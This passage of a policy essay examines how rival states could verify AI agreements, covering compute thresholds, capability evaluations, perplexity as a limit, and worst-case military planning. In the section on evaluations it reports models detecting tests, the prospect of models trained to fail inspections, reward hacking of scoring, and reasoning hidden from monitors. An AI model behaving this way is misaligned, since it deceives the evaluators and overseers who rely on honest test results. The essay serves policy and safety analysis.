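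Daley expects the same argument over a compute threshold. Negotiators would have to decide how large an undeclared run inspectors must be able to find, how quickly and with what probability, and how to count a run split between several companies. Anyone who wanted to block the agreement could keep describing new ways to cheat. Daley proposes that governments agree in advance which kinds of cheating a verification system must withstand, then have independent teams test the system and report their results with margins of error. A sceptic would then at least have to give a figure, which David Sacks's claim that "we can't verify" lacks.

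A demand for near certainty can be sincere rather than tactical if one missed project could decide the contest. The two camps may agree about what a satellite can detect but disagree about whether that is adequate, because one expects a secret project to take ten years and the other expects it to take one. Their disagreement is about how fast AI can advance on limited hardware, so better cameras would not resolve it.

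### Whether better monitoring can make agreement harder

Daley argues that progress in monitoring can do harm by worsening the cycle in which a host's secrecy leads its rival's politicians to demand more access, which makes the host more secretive. Better analysis gets more out of less data, but a host that cannot tell how much a rival's software will infer from a few harmless-looking records assumes the worst and offers even less.

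In the alarm example, suppose better satellite analysis cuts the share of innocent sites wrongly flagged from 5 percent to 1 percent. Inspectors then have about 14 alarms to follow up instead of 54, and the host is better off unless each visit now reveals nearly four times as much as before. If only the satellite analysis improves, each visit reveals no more than it used to, and agreement becomes easier. But if the same software also lets the rival learn far more from every log and measurement that inspectors take home, the host could be worse off despite having fewer visits.

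*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* argues that technology makes agreement easier when the host can confirm exactly what it collects, and harder when it helps states hide violations, because inspectors then need to see more. AI may make agreement harder on both counts, since it can help a state cheat, and a host has no simple way to confirm what a rival's model has inferred from the data.

The historical record only partly supports Daley's claim. Better satellites helped make the missile limits of 1972 possible. Seismology improved greatly after 1963, and in 1996 governments agreed on a treaty banning all nuclear tests. The US Senate rejected it three years later, partly because senators doubted that anyone could detect small or muffled explosions. So the standard for verification can rise as monitoring improves, which is consistent with the political half of Daley's argument. But Daley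 names no case in which better monitoring itself prevented an otherwise achievable agreement.

Better monitoring will probably make agreement easier for clusters above 10 megawatts, where satellites can do much of the monitoring from outside. Daley's worry applies more to smaller sites, because finding them takes utility records, informants and visits, all of which a host has reason to fear.

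## Whether anyone can measure what a rival's AI can do

A government that finds a rival's data centre and counts the chips knows how much computing power the rival has. It still has to work out how good a model the rival has trained on those chips, what that model can do, and whether the rival's armed forces can use it. It could get any one of these wrong while getting the others right.

### From chips to a model

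In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate how much computing goes into the company's models. Most of the Claude models it released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and some took far fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. A training run of 10²⁶ operations occupies about 32,000 chips for 90 days, and Anthropic needed less than that for some models that advanced the frontier of AI.

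The explanation is better training methods. Researchers can measure the improvement by comparing models with equal scores. If one developer needs C₁ operations to reach a certain score, and another reaches it T years later with only C₂, training efficiency has improved each year by a factor of

(C₁ ÷ C₂)^(1/T).

If a score took 10²⁶ operations to reach two years ago and takes 10²⁵ today, efficiency has improved about 3.2 times a year. Epoch AI makes a more elaborate estimate of this kind. It combines many tests into one index of capability, then uses statistics to separate the progress that came from more training compute from the progress that came from better software. But the method requires knowing how much compute each model took, which companies usually keep secret. It can give a rate for the industry, but not for a military laboratory that publishes neither its compute nor its scores.

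Recent measurements suggest that progress has sped up. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, analysed how quickly OpenAI's models have become better at predicting text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the improvement since February 2026 has been about seven times faster than in the previous four years. That figure combines the effects of better methods and bigger computers, and OpenAI credits both. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, puts more weight on methods. He thinks a developer that did nothing to slow itself down might stay at the frontier without any run above 10²⁶ operations, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

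A tenfold gain in efficiency would shrink the 32,000-chip run to 3,200 chips drawing about 4.5 megawatts. Satellite searches seem to become unreliable below about 10 megawatts, so analysts would probably miss a project they could once have measured from orbit. A developer that kept all 32,000 chips could instead finish in nine days.

Daley, writing in War on the Rocks, distinguishes the problem of improving methods from two others. Inspectors may fail to detect a hidden cluster, or fail to add up a run split between several companies. But even if they find every chip and count every operation correctly, better methods may still give the developer a model that rival governments thought the compute limit had ruled out.

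One response is to lower the threshold. Laws in California and New York use 10²⁶ operations to decide which models count as frontier models, and since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently and so has more capable models below the current threshold. Similarly, if the United States and China accepted equal limits on compute, the country with better methods would get better models.

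Counting chips is still worthwhile. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, since developers need so much of it for experiments and for generating training data. A government can also roughly estimate the upper limit of a rival's AI capabilities by asking what its own researchers could do with the rival's chips. This works better for the country that leads in AI. American officials who know the best methods might assume that a Chinese laboratory will do no better with the same hardware, but Chinese officials without that knowledge have no such baseline for judging American laboratories. Even the leader's estimate is wrong if the rival discovers something new.

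A developer can also save computing through distillation, in which it asks someone else's strong model a large number of questions and trains a weaker model to reproduce the answers, along with any reasoning the strong model shows. The developer then benefits from the computing that went into the strong model without having run any of it on its own chips.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* treats distillation as one part of "drafting", a term from cycling for riding in another rider's slipstream. Chinese companies can also adopt efficiency gains that American ones have already proved, train on the same specialised data at lower cost, and pick up ideas from blog posts or spies. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind the United States and would be 13 to 14 months behind without drafting. An analyst who ignored drafting would think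 them about twice as far behind as they are. Drafting would help them much less in overtaking American companies than it does in keeping up.

Computing also matters after training is over. Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor, in *Is AI progress slowing down?*, described in 2024 how developers were turning to models that "think" for longer before they answer. They expected the gains to be unpredictable and to vary a good deal between subjects. A user can also have a model try the same task repeatedly. If it finds a working attack on a computer system once in every hundred tries, and the user can tell when it has, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

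1 − 0.99ᵏ.

That is 5 percent for five tries and 99 percent for 500, with the same weights. A spy who stole the weights would still need to know how many chips the rival was willing to use to run the model.

### What a test can show

When an evaluator can run a model, success at a task is good evidence that the model can do it, but failure may only mean that the evaluator prompted it badly or stopped too soon. This is a problem for arms control, because enforcing a limit on what models can do requires evidence that a model can't do something. The developer may also have a reason to want a low score, as it would under Baker's example of a rule that stops training once a model's score for cyberattack skill passes a set level.

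In late 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, told models to take control of a simulated company network it had built. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The later GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, and a typical success by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports AISI's view that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guiding the model could all improve the results, so it would be risky to conclude that nobody could get GPT-5.6 Sol to succeed. But the network had no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The scores may therefore understate what a skilled team could do with these models and overstate how they would fare against an alert opponent.

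Scores also become less precise as models improve. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a human programmer would take to do software tasks that the model completes half the time. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, the estimate was 12 hours, but the margin of error ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that the model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few tasks remained that could show the limit of its ability. Lee also points out that such tests use self-contained tasks with clear answers, unlike much real work.

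The required success rate makes an even larger difference. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50 percent success rate but only 27 minutes at 80 percent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The 50 percent figure would matter to a hacker who can try again, while the 80 percent figure would matter to an officer who needs the system to work the first time.

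Some models also notice that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends. Considering that possibility may not change a model's behavior, but Anthropic's own audit linked awareness of being tested to an actual choice in 43 percent of transcripts, up from 32 percent for the earlier Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company does not report the size or even the direction of the effect.

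OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models would respect warnings, then looked at how the same models handled similar situations in real programming work. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. One might have expected the opposite, with models behaving better when they detect that they are being watched. Models passed 61.3 percent of the time when they correctly identified what the test was about, but only 22.8 percent of the time when they took it for a test of resisting malicious instructions. The test and the real cases matched only roughly, but it seems that a score can depend heavily on what the model infers the examiner is looking for.

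Those experiments concern behaviour more than ability, and none of the developers was trying to fool anyone. A government that wanted its AI to look weak could train a model to fail at anything resembling an inspection.

Scores can also be too high, because a model may exploit a gap in the scoring system and get points without doing the task. The security company Gray Swan found that this happened in 0.8 percent of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*. An evaluator who didn't read the transcripts could badly overrate a model that does this often.

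Outsiders usually can't test a developer's best model. In November 2026, Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 186.3 on the company's own version of Epoch AI's index, against 179.4 for the best model it had released. This gap also affects judgements of how fast development is moving. METR, which Anthropic invited to examine its internal data, concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could have argued that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump.

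Anthropic redacted much of METR's report, even though it had chosen METR as an evaluator and wanted the public to believe it. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster. A government seems unlikely to be more open with inspectors from a rival state.

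Even a reliable score would show only whether a model met a technical rule. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* acknowledges that the rule might still fail to achieve what the governments wanted.

### From a model to an army

Even a government that knew everything about a rival's AI model would have to guess how much the model helped the rival's army. *Artificial Intelligence on the Battlefield* (Davis, 2019) describes AI as an enabling technology, which makes existing systems more useful if they already produce a lot of data. The Pentagon's Project Maven, for instance, began by helping analysts find Islamic State fighters. An army with few drones and satellites would have had little data for such a program to search.

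An army that wants AI to find mobile missile launchers needs data, including pictures of the enemy's launchers, some of them camouflaged. The enemy will try to prevent it from getting them. The army also needs integration, so that images reach the model and the model's findings reach a weapon before the launcher drives away. Its crews need enough training with the system to know when to trust its results. It also needs a doctrine, meaning settled rules for how its forces fight, including who can order a strike and on what evidence.

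Some invented figures show how much these other things can matter. Suppose the model recognises 95 percent of the launchers in the pictures it receives. Satellites photograph a given launcher in time on 40 percent of occasions, the warning reaches a missile crew in time in half of those cases, and a commander approves the strike in 70 percent of them. The army then gets as far as firing at

0.95 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.7 ≈ 13 percent

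of the launchers. A much better model that recognised 99 percent would raise this to about 14 percent, while enough satellites to double the coverage would raise it to 27 percent. A rival that had tested only the model would have measured the part that made the least difference.

Outsiders can observe satellites, exercises and purchases of equipment, but they cannot easily observe whether officers trust the software. Narayanan and his co-authors similarly think product development and adoption limit AI's economic effects more than the models' abilities do. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian thinks American observers of China often overlook these steps and mistake resources for useful capabilities.

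The argument is weaker for cyberattack, where test scores probably come closest to measuring military power. As Davis notes, computer networks are a natural setting for AI because everything in them is already digital. An attacker with a model that can take over a well-protected network for $168 doesn't need a satellite or a missile crew, but still needs to know which systems are worth attacking and when.

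Davis adds that a state's ability to find its enemy's nuclear missiles could disturb deterrence, and so could the mere perception that it has this ability.

### A dispute over a yardstick

AI companies also need a measure of capability if they are to agree on when to slow down. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed one in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Developers would set common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

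Perplexity is a measure of how well a model predicts text. In pretraining, the first main stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. Its developers then try it on text they have held back. If that text has n tokens, and the model gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n.

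Perplexity is e raised to the power of the log-perplexity. If a model gave the three tokens in a passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the log-perplexity would be about 1.39 and the perplexity would be 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Perfect prediction would give a perplexity of 1.

On OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and GPT-6.2 Astra 0.761. With natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. The numerical drop is small, but GPT-3.5 was a fluent chatbot, and Pachocki writes that a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. He expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but says he doesn't know what they will be.

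Ordinary tests run out of hard questions, but a model's text prediction can keep improving. A developer can also measure it before anyone has thought of a test for the next dangerous skill. However, an improvement in prediction is only a sign that some new skill may be coming.

Pachocki himself lists other weaknesses. Companies use different data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity leaves out improvements made after pretraining. And no text is fully predictable, so perplexity can't fall all the way to the level of perfect prediction. Nobody knows how low it can go, and near that limit small improvements in perplexity may mean large gains in ability.

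Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied in December. He published Anthropic's figures for pretraining loss, another name for log-perplexity, and called it an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. His main objection is to what it leaves out. After pretraining comes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. As 机器之心 sets out, OpenAI's own models show how much this second stage can add:

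| Model | OpenAI's log-perplexity | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score similarly on the measure, though they were released almost three years apart.

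Kaplan also thinks developers could easily game perplexity. They could end pretraining in a slightly different way, or train the model on an additional objective, and get a worse perplexity without harming the finished product. Customers don't choose models by perplexity, so the worse number wouldn't hurt sales. A company could get a worse score on a general index of ability only by making its product worse or lying.

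Kaplan's last objection is that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards smaller models with heavier reinforcement learning, which he considers more dangerous because a model can learn to cheat from one badly designed reward. In Anthropic's audits of four recent models, those with stronger pretraining misbehaved less, with scores falling from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because the largest model was also the most aware of being tested. He also concedes that models with stronger pretraining can do more of their reasoning where monitors cannot read it.

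He would keep perplexity as an early warning and add tests of the finished model and of its ability to evade monitoring, along with measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Kaplan is more convincing on whether perplexity alone could serve as a limit, and Pachocki had already conceded much of the point by proposing to use it with other measurements. But tests of the finished model can still miss abilities that testers did not elicit.

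### Perplexity between rival states

If the United States and China wanted to use perplexity in an agreement, they would need a common unit. Models cut text into tokens in different ways, and this alone changes the score. Suppose a second model cuts the three-token passage above into six tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2. Both models give the whole passage a probability of 1/64, so they predict it equally well, but the second has a perplexity of 2 instead of 4. Inspectors could correct for this by averaging over characters rather than tokens.

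Agreeing on which text to test on would be harder. OpenAI acknowledges that code is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of their training data. A test in English might likewise make a model trained mainly on Chinese look weaker than it is. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief does not consider the scores directly comparable even between American laboratories.

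Inspectors would also need the model as it was at the end of pretraining, which developers do not normally release, and proof that the finished model came from it. Hashes and re-run samples could help prove this, but they would not show that the host had pretrained the model as well as it could. Between companies, a perplexity slightly worse than it should be might be an engineering accident, but a rival state would have to assume that it could be deliberate.

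One advantage of using perplexity in an agreement between rivals is that a host might be willing to share it, since a single number reveals far less than a model's weights or training data. It still reveals something, and OpenAI admitted that publishing its own figures gave competitors a clearer picture of where it stood. Inspecting the finished model's abilities would be more informative, but the host would have to let a rival's experts spend days and a great deal of computing power trying to get the most dangerous behaviour they could out of its best model.

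## Why a state that cannot see a rival's AI may assume the worst

A defence ministry has to decide what to prepare for even when nobody can tell it how good a rival's AI is. Its planning figure, the level of rival strength it prepares for, may be higher than the level it thinks most likely. A high planning figure can result from prudence, error or both, so it does not by itself show that the ministry has overestimated its rival, although people who argue that opacity produces overestimates often cite such figures.

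### The arithmetic of caution

Suppose analysts put a rival's strength at 10 on some scale, meaning that they think it as likely to be above 10 as below. Suppose also that falling short is four times as costly to the ministry as overshooting by the same amount. Raising the planning figure by one small step then saves 4 if the rival turns out to be stronger than the figure, and wastes 1 if the rival turns out to be weaker. If F is the chance that the rival is weaker, another step is worthwhile as long as

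4 × (1 − F) > F.

The two sides are equal when F is 0.8, so the ministry should plan for the 80th percentile of the estimate. The rival has an 80% chance of falling below that level.

How high that is depends on how uncertain the analysts are. A rival might be several times stronger than they expect but cannot have less than zero strength, so a lopsided curve called a lognormal distribution suits the problem. Its spread, sigma, measures the uncertainty, and the 80th percentile is

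median × e^(0.84 × sigma).

With a sigma of 0.3, the rival's strength has an 80 percent chance of lying between about 7 and 15, and the planning figure is 13. With a sigma of 1, that range is about 3 to 36, and the planning figure is 23. The middle estimate is 10 in both cases, so the planning figure is higher only because the uncertainty is greater.

A sigma of 0.3 is close to the uncertainty in Epoch AI's satellite estimates of a known data centre's power. Nobody has a comparable figure for military software, so the sigma of 1 is only an illustration.

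The cost ratio matters as much as the uncertainty:

| Cost of falling short, compared with overshooting | Percentile to plan for | Planning figure, sigma 0.3 | Planning figure, sigma 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 20th | 8 | 4 |
| Equal | 50th | 10 | 10 |
| 4 times | 80th | 13 | 23 |
| 99 times | 99th | 20 | 102 |

The bottom row describes a government that thinks a stronger rival could win everything. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist Karl Mueller argues that leaders might attack first if they feared that a rival would soon be able to use AI to destroy their nuclear forces, even if no AI could make that possible. James Fearon, in the same volume, thinks advanced AI is unlikely to make such a strike reliable, because the attacker could not test it properly and the defender could use decoys or other ways of delivering its weapons. A government persuaded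 by Fearon's argument would lower its planning figure without learning anything new about the rival's AI.

The top row shows that uncertainty can also push the figure down. If overshooting is the worse mistake, a government should prepare for less when it can see less. Overshooting wastes money, and it does further harm when the rival responds to it. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary for most of the 1960s, warned President Johnson of this in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*. He wrote that the Soviet Union seemed to see American forces as a possible first-strike threat, just as the Americans saw Soviet ones. He thought this was why it was putting small missiles in hardened and scattered silos.

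McNamara also showed how a government can plan for the worst without believing it. "Security depends upon assuming a worst plausible case," he said in his "Mutual Deterrence" speech (1967). But in the same speech he said that the Soviet Union could not destroy America's ability to retaliate, would not be able to in the foreseeable future, and was probably not trying to. He called Soviet intentions "in a sense" irrelevant, because the United States would keep that ability either way.

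So a state may prepare for more than its rival has without having misjudged the rival. A ministry that follows the four-to-one rule perfectly will over-prepare four times in five. To show that it misjudged the rival, a historian would have to find that its middle estimates were too high much more than half the time. The historian can also test whether prudence explains a high planning figure. If it does, the figure should fall when the government gets a clearer view of the rival, even if the middle estimate stays the same.

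This arithmetic applies to tanks as well as software, but the uncertainty may be greater for software. *AI and International Stability* (2021), from the Washington think tank CNAS, suggests that governments may find it harder to judge who is stronger as military strength comes to depend more on software. It adds that AI could instead make this easier by helping intelligence agencies analyse what they collect, in which case planning figures would come down.

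### How a plan turns into a belief

McNamara could keep his plan separate from his belief because he knew both, but other officials may see only one number. At a NATO meeting in 1963, an admiral presented the alliance's assessment of Soviet forces. McNamara (1963) then said that recent American studies had found a range of possible numbers of Soviet divisions, and that the admiral's figures were at the upper end. Without his comment, ministers could easily have mistaken the top of the range for the best estimate. The briefing's figures for Soviet missiles, however, were slightly lower than the American ones, so not all its estimates were high.

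An estimate can become inflated when one office passes it to another without explaining it. Suppose an office shares its planning figure of 23 but not how it reached that figure. The second office mistakes 23 for the middle estimate, applies the same four-to-one rule with the same uncertainty, and reports 54. The figure is now more than five times the original estimate, though nobody has learned anything new about the rival. Such omissions are common in government work. The economist Charles Manski observes that public policy analyses regularly predict a single number, usually without indicating how uncertain it is.

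Caution can also build up within a single estimate. *The Perils of Prudence* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1986) described how American regulators estimated the risk of cancer from chemicals. At each step, from emissions to exposure to the effect of a dose, they chose an assumption that made the risk look higher. If analysts multiply five independent factors and double the expected value of each, their estimate is 32 times the expected risk. Senior officials at the Environmental Protection Agency usually saw only the upper bound, not the most likely value.

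An estimate of a rival's military AI also multiplies several factors, such as how many chips the rival has, how efficiently it trains on them, and how much of the result its army uses. Taking the 80th percentile makes sense for the overall estimate, but taking it for each factor makes the product too high. If five independent factors contribute equally to the sigma of 1 in the earlier example, taking the 80th percentile of each raises the planning figure from 23 to 66, and the rival has only about a 3 percent chance of exceeding it.

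A government can add such a margin at many points when it assesses a rival's AI. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* lists things a government may not know, including what a rival has developed on its own, what it has stolen, what it knows about the government's own AI, and whether the government should trust its own intelligence agencies.

Britain's assessments of Iraq are some evidence that this happens with weapons intelligence. *Iraq WMD assessments, pre-July 2002*, a section of the Iraq Inquiry's report, quotes the Butler Report, a 2004 official review. The review found signs that the Joint Intelligence Committee, which prepares assessments for British ministers, had been estimating Iraq's capabilities on an "over-cautious or worst case basis", and that this was "not always declared as such".

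The review also praised the committee's work on Iraq's nuclear programme, which was thorough, considered other explanations and admitted earlier mistakes. The assessments of chemical and biological weapons considered fewer alternatives, judged Iraq's declarations by a different standard of proof, and leaned towards the worst case. The review acknowledged that these programmes were harder to assess because they could use dual-use materials. AI is also dual use, so analysts may have the same trouble with it. But analysts had other reasons to suspect Iraq, which had used chemical weapons before and was deceiving United Nations inspectors.

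The nuclear assessments are also evidence that analysts can consider a worst case without coming to believe it. The same committee, studying the same secretive government, said how good its sources were and what else the evidence might mean. Analysts of AI could do the same by reporting the middle estimate, the range and the planning figure separately.

### Bluffs and secrets

A rival can add to the uncertainty on purpose. Saddam Hussein told his inner circle that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction but refused to remove outsiders' doubts, because he thought the truth would encourage his enemies to attack. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) uses this case to introduce a model of "deterrence by doubt".

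In the model, a small state decides whether to pay for a weapons programme, which may fail. It then decides whether to admit inspectors, who never make mistakes. Finally, a big power decides whether to attack. Its leader may be a dove who never attacks, a hawk who always does, or an opportunist who attacks if the risk of facing advanced weapons is low enough.

If inspections always reveal who is armed, an unarmed state has no protection from the opportunist and therefore a strong reason to arm. Without inspections, doubt about whether the state is armed gives it some protection even if it has no weapons. Ambiguity can therefore reduce the spread of weapons and leave even the big power better off. This holds only when weapons are moderately expensive. The small state would not buy very expensive weapons anyway, and it would probably buy cheap ones with or without inspections.

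The model gives only limited support to the idea that bluffing causes overestimates, because it assumes the big power allows for bluffing. Suppose that three in ten small states in this position are armed. The big power then gives each of them a 30 percent chance of being armed, which is too high for the seven that are not and too low for the three that are, so the errors cancel out. Ambiguity can protect an unarmed state only if similar states are sometimes armed. Ambiguity also makes the big power less certain, and a ministry that fears falling short will then raise its planning figure. But the big power's average belief is too high only if it fails to allow for bluffing.

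States also hide strength. Baliga and Sjöström mention Israel, whose ambiguity about nuclear weapons may deter enemies without inviting sanctions or a regional arms race. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* models a country with two possible enemies, one that would attack if the country were weak and another that would attack to stop it becoming strong. The country may do best to keep both uncertain about its strength. A government with an advanced AI programme could face a similar choice if it wants to impress a neighbour without prompting a stronger rival to cut off its supply of chips.

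Bluffing is probably easier with software than with missiles. A government that wants to exaggerate its missile force has to build decoys that look real from above, whereas a laboratory can run a system a hundred times and publish only the best result. This bluff fails once outsiders can test the system, so it suits a secret military model better than a commercial product. But software also makes it easier to hide strength, because a developer only has to withhold its best model. If rivals conceal strong systems more often than they exaggerate weak ones, their secrecy will lead others to underestimate them.

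### People who gain from alarm

Some people benefit when their own government thinks a rival is strong. The missile gap was a major issue in the 1960 presidential campaign, but it turned out to be "exactly the reverse" of what people had understood, McNamara says in *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*. Armed services also compete for money. For the financial years 1967 to 1971, the American services proposed to spend $50.5 billion on strategic forces, and McNamara recommended $27.3 billion, according to his budget memorandum *Recommended FY67 71 SRF*.

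The services wanted $23.2 billion more than McNamara thought necessary, but this does not show that they exaggerated Soviet strength, since two people can agree about an enemy and disagree about how many missiles to buy. McNamara was cautious himself. That year he gave special attention to threats greater than those in the latest intelligence estimates, partly because he thought the Soviet Union might duplicate recent American progress. A government could easily reason the same way about AI. If its own laboratories have just made a breakthrough, it knows the breakthrough is possible and cannot rule out that a rival has made it too.

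AI companies don't all benefit from a high estimate of China's AI capabilities, although the loudest or best-connected ones might. A company that wants government contracts or lighter regulation gains if officials think China is close behind. One that wants to sell chips to China gains if officials think the sales would do little harm, and one looking for investors may want to seem far ahead of everyone.

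People can also lean towards alarm without gaining anything from it. Jervis argued in 1968 that decision-makers generally see other states as more hostile than they are. Some officials feel a duty to be suspicious. Others find it hard to imagine that anyone could fear their own country, so they see no innocent reason for a rival to arm. Jervis cited an experiment in which advanced students of police administration saw more violence in ambiguous pictures than beginners did, and he thought diplomats' training might affect them similarly. British Foreign Office officials overestimated German aggressiveness before the First World War. The same suspicion would have served them well in the 1930s, when people with professional experience of foreign affairs were more common among the opponents of appeasement than among its supporters.

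Jervis did not conclude that governments should try to correct this tendency. He weighed the likelihood and harm of an unnecessary arms race against those of trusting an enemy, and thought decision-makers might reasonably fear the second more. The same reasoning underlies the planning figure, though here it applies to a rival's intentions.

But believing that a rival is hostile is different from believing that it is strong. In *War and misperception*, Jervis (1988) argues that war is most likely when a state overestimates its rival's hostility and underestimates its capabilities. Evidence that officials are habitually suspicious therefore does not show that they overestimate what a rival's AI can do. Suspicion may still lead them to plan for a stronger rival, because being underprepared is more dangerous against a state that intends to attack.

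Researchers could test whether self-interest distorts estimates of AI by comparing the estimates of people who have something to gain with those of people who don't. If the two groups gave similar figures, self-interest would not explain much. People with something to gain exaggerate threats of every kind. Their opponents could eventually cite satellite counts of missiles, but there may never be a similar count for a secret AI model.

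### Seeing one rival where there are many

Jervis also proposed that people tend to see a rival's behaviour as more centralised, disciplined and coordinated than it is. They know about the quarrels and blunders inside their own government, but see only what another government finally does. In the late 1880s, German and American agents in Samoa provoked each other while their governments were trying to settle their dispute. Each government tended to assume that its own agents were obeying instructions and that the other side's behaviour was official policy. Democrats and Republicans in the House of Representatives likewise each tended to think the other party was more united.

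This habit could lead a state to overestimate a rival's AI capabilities. Suppose a country has 100,000 advanced chips, divided equally among five competing companies. An outsider who thinks of the companies as a single national programme will expect a training run on 100,000 chips, although none of them can train on more than 20,000. The outsider may also assume that the army can use the best model from any company, and that each company knows what the others have discovered.

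Dual use makes this mistake harder to notice. Jervis warned that people often treat evidence as proof of their theory when it fits other theories equally well. In 1940, the British and Norwegians took the sight of German ships heading north as confirmation that Germany was trying to break out into the Atlantic, but the ships' course also fitted an invasion of Norway, which was the real plan. A new data centre may fit both a national military programme and a company's plan to sell more chatbots.

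The assumption of unity would be correct if the rival government could order the companies to pool their chips and staff. An outsider should therefore look for signs of pooling, such as engineers moving between companies or one project using several companies' data centres. Even without such signs, a cautious planner may raise the planning figure because a government could force the companies together in a crisis, but that possibility does not make the country a single programme today. People mistakenly assumed that foreign governments were unified long before software existed, but a chip's usefulness depends heavily on who can combine it with others, and outsiders cannot easily see that.

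### From a demonstration to an army

Outsiders may judge a rival by its best test scores because these are often public, while the failures of its military AI are usually secret. CNAS warns that AI systems can seem "deceptively capable", doing better than people in some laboratory tests and then failing badly when conditions change. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* adds that war is especially unpredictable because an enemy is trying to make the system fail.

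Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, argues that analysts of national power pay too much attention to a country's ability to invent things and too little to diffusion, the process by which a new technology spreads through its economy. A country with brilliant laboratories and slow diffusion will look stronger than it is. Ding's historical example is the Soviet Union after the Second World War, and he thinks China has a similar weakness today. In the late nineteenth century, by contrast, the United States was better at spreading new technologies than at inventing them, so an observer who counted only inventions would have underestimated it.

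Armies have their own version of this problem. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, writes that being ahead in a technology is less than half of what it takes to turn it into military power, because armed forces also have to work out how to fight with it. He describes how people's confidence in a new technology may differ from its real effectiveness over three periods:

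- **Hype.** People think the technology works better than it does. If armed forces adopt it at this stage, users may trust it too much and stop looking for its mistakes, which researchers call automation bias. In 2003, crews of American Patriot missile batteries relied on a system that misidentified friendly aircraft, and shot some of them down.
- **Trust gap.** The technology has improved, but early disappointments or accidents have made people doubt it. In the American Civil War, leading Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles although better ones were available.
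- **Calibration.** With experience, people's expectations come to match what the technology can do.

Horowitz calls this a conceptual model and does not test it with data on AI. Some technologies skip the hype, as DVD players did.

The model describes how far people trust technology they might use themselves, not how they judge a rival's. But officials who expect too much of their own military AI will probably expect too much of a rival's too. That alone need not make the rival look stronger, because they would be overrating both sides. A gap could open up later, when a government lowers its expectations of its own systems after seeing them crash, misidentify targets and annoy their operators. It sees much less of the rival's failures, so its view of the rival's AI may remain in the hype period after its view of its own has become realistic.

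If that is right, we would expect a government to overestimate a rival's AI most when it knows its own systems' faults well but can see few of its rival's. Intelligence reports about accidents in the rival's army would help correct the error. All weapons sometimes disappoint their users, but with AI, anyone can try a commercial model and be impressed, while few people see a military one at work.

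Horowitz's second period would produce the opposite error, because generals who have lost faith in their own AI might doubt that a rival's AI works even when it does.

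## The view that states err in both directions, and the historical record

On the opposing view, poor visibility makes estimates of a rival worse in both directions, and something else, such as a boast or a mistaken theory about the rival, determines whether they lean high or low. In the earlier example with a middle estimate of 10, greater uncertainty makes the errors larger, but analysts still guess too low as often as too high.

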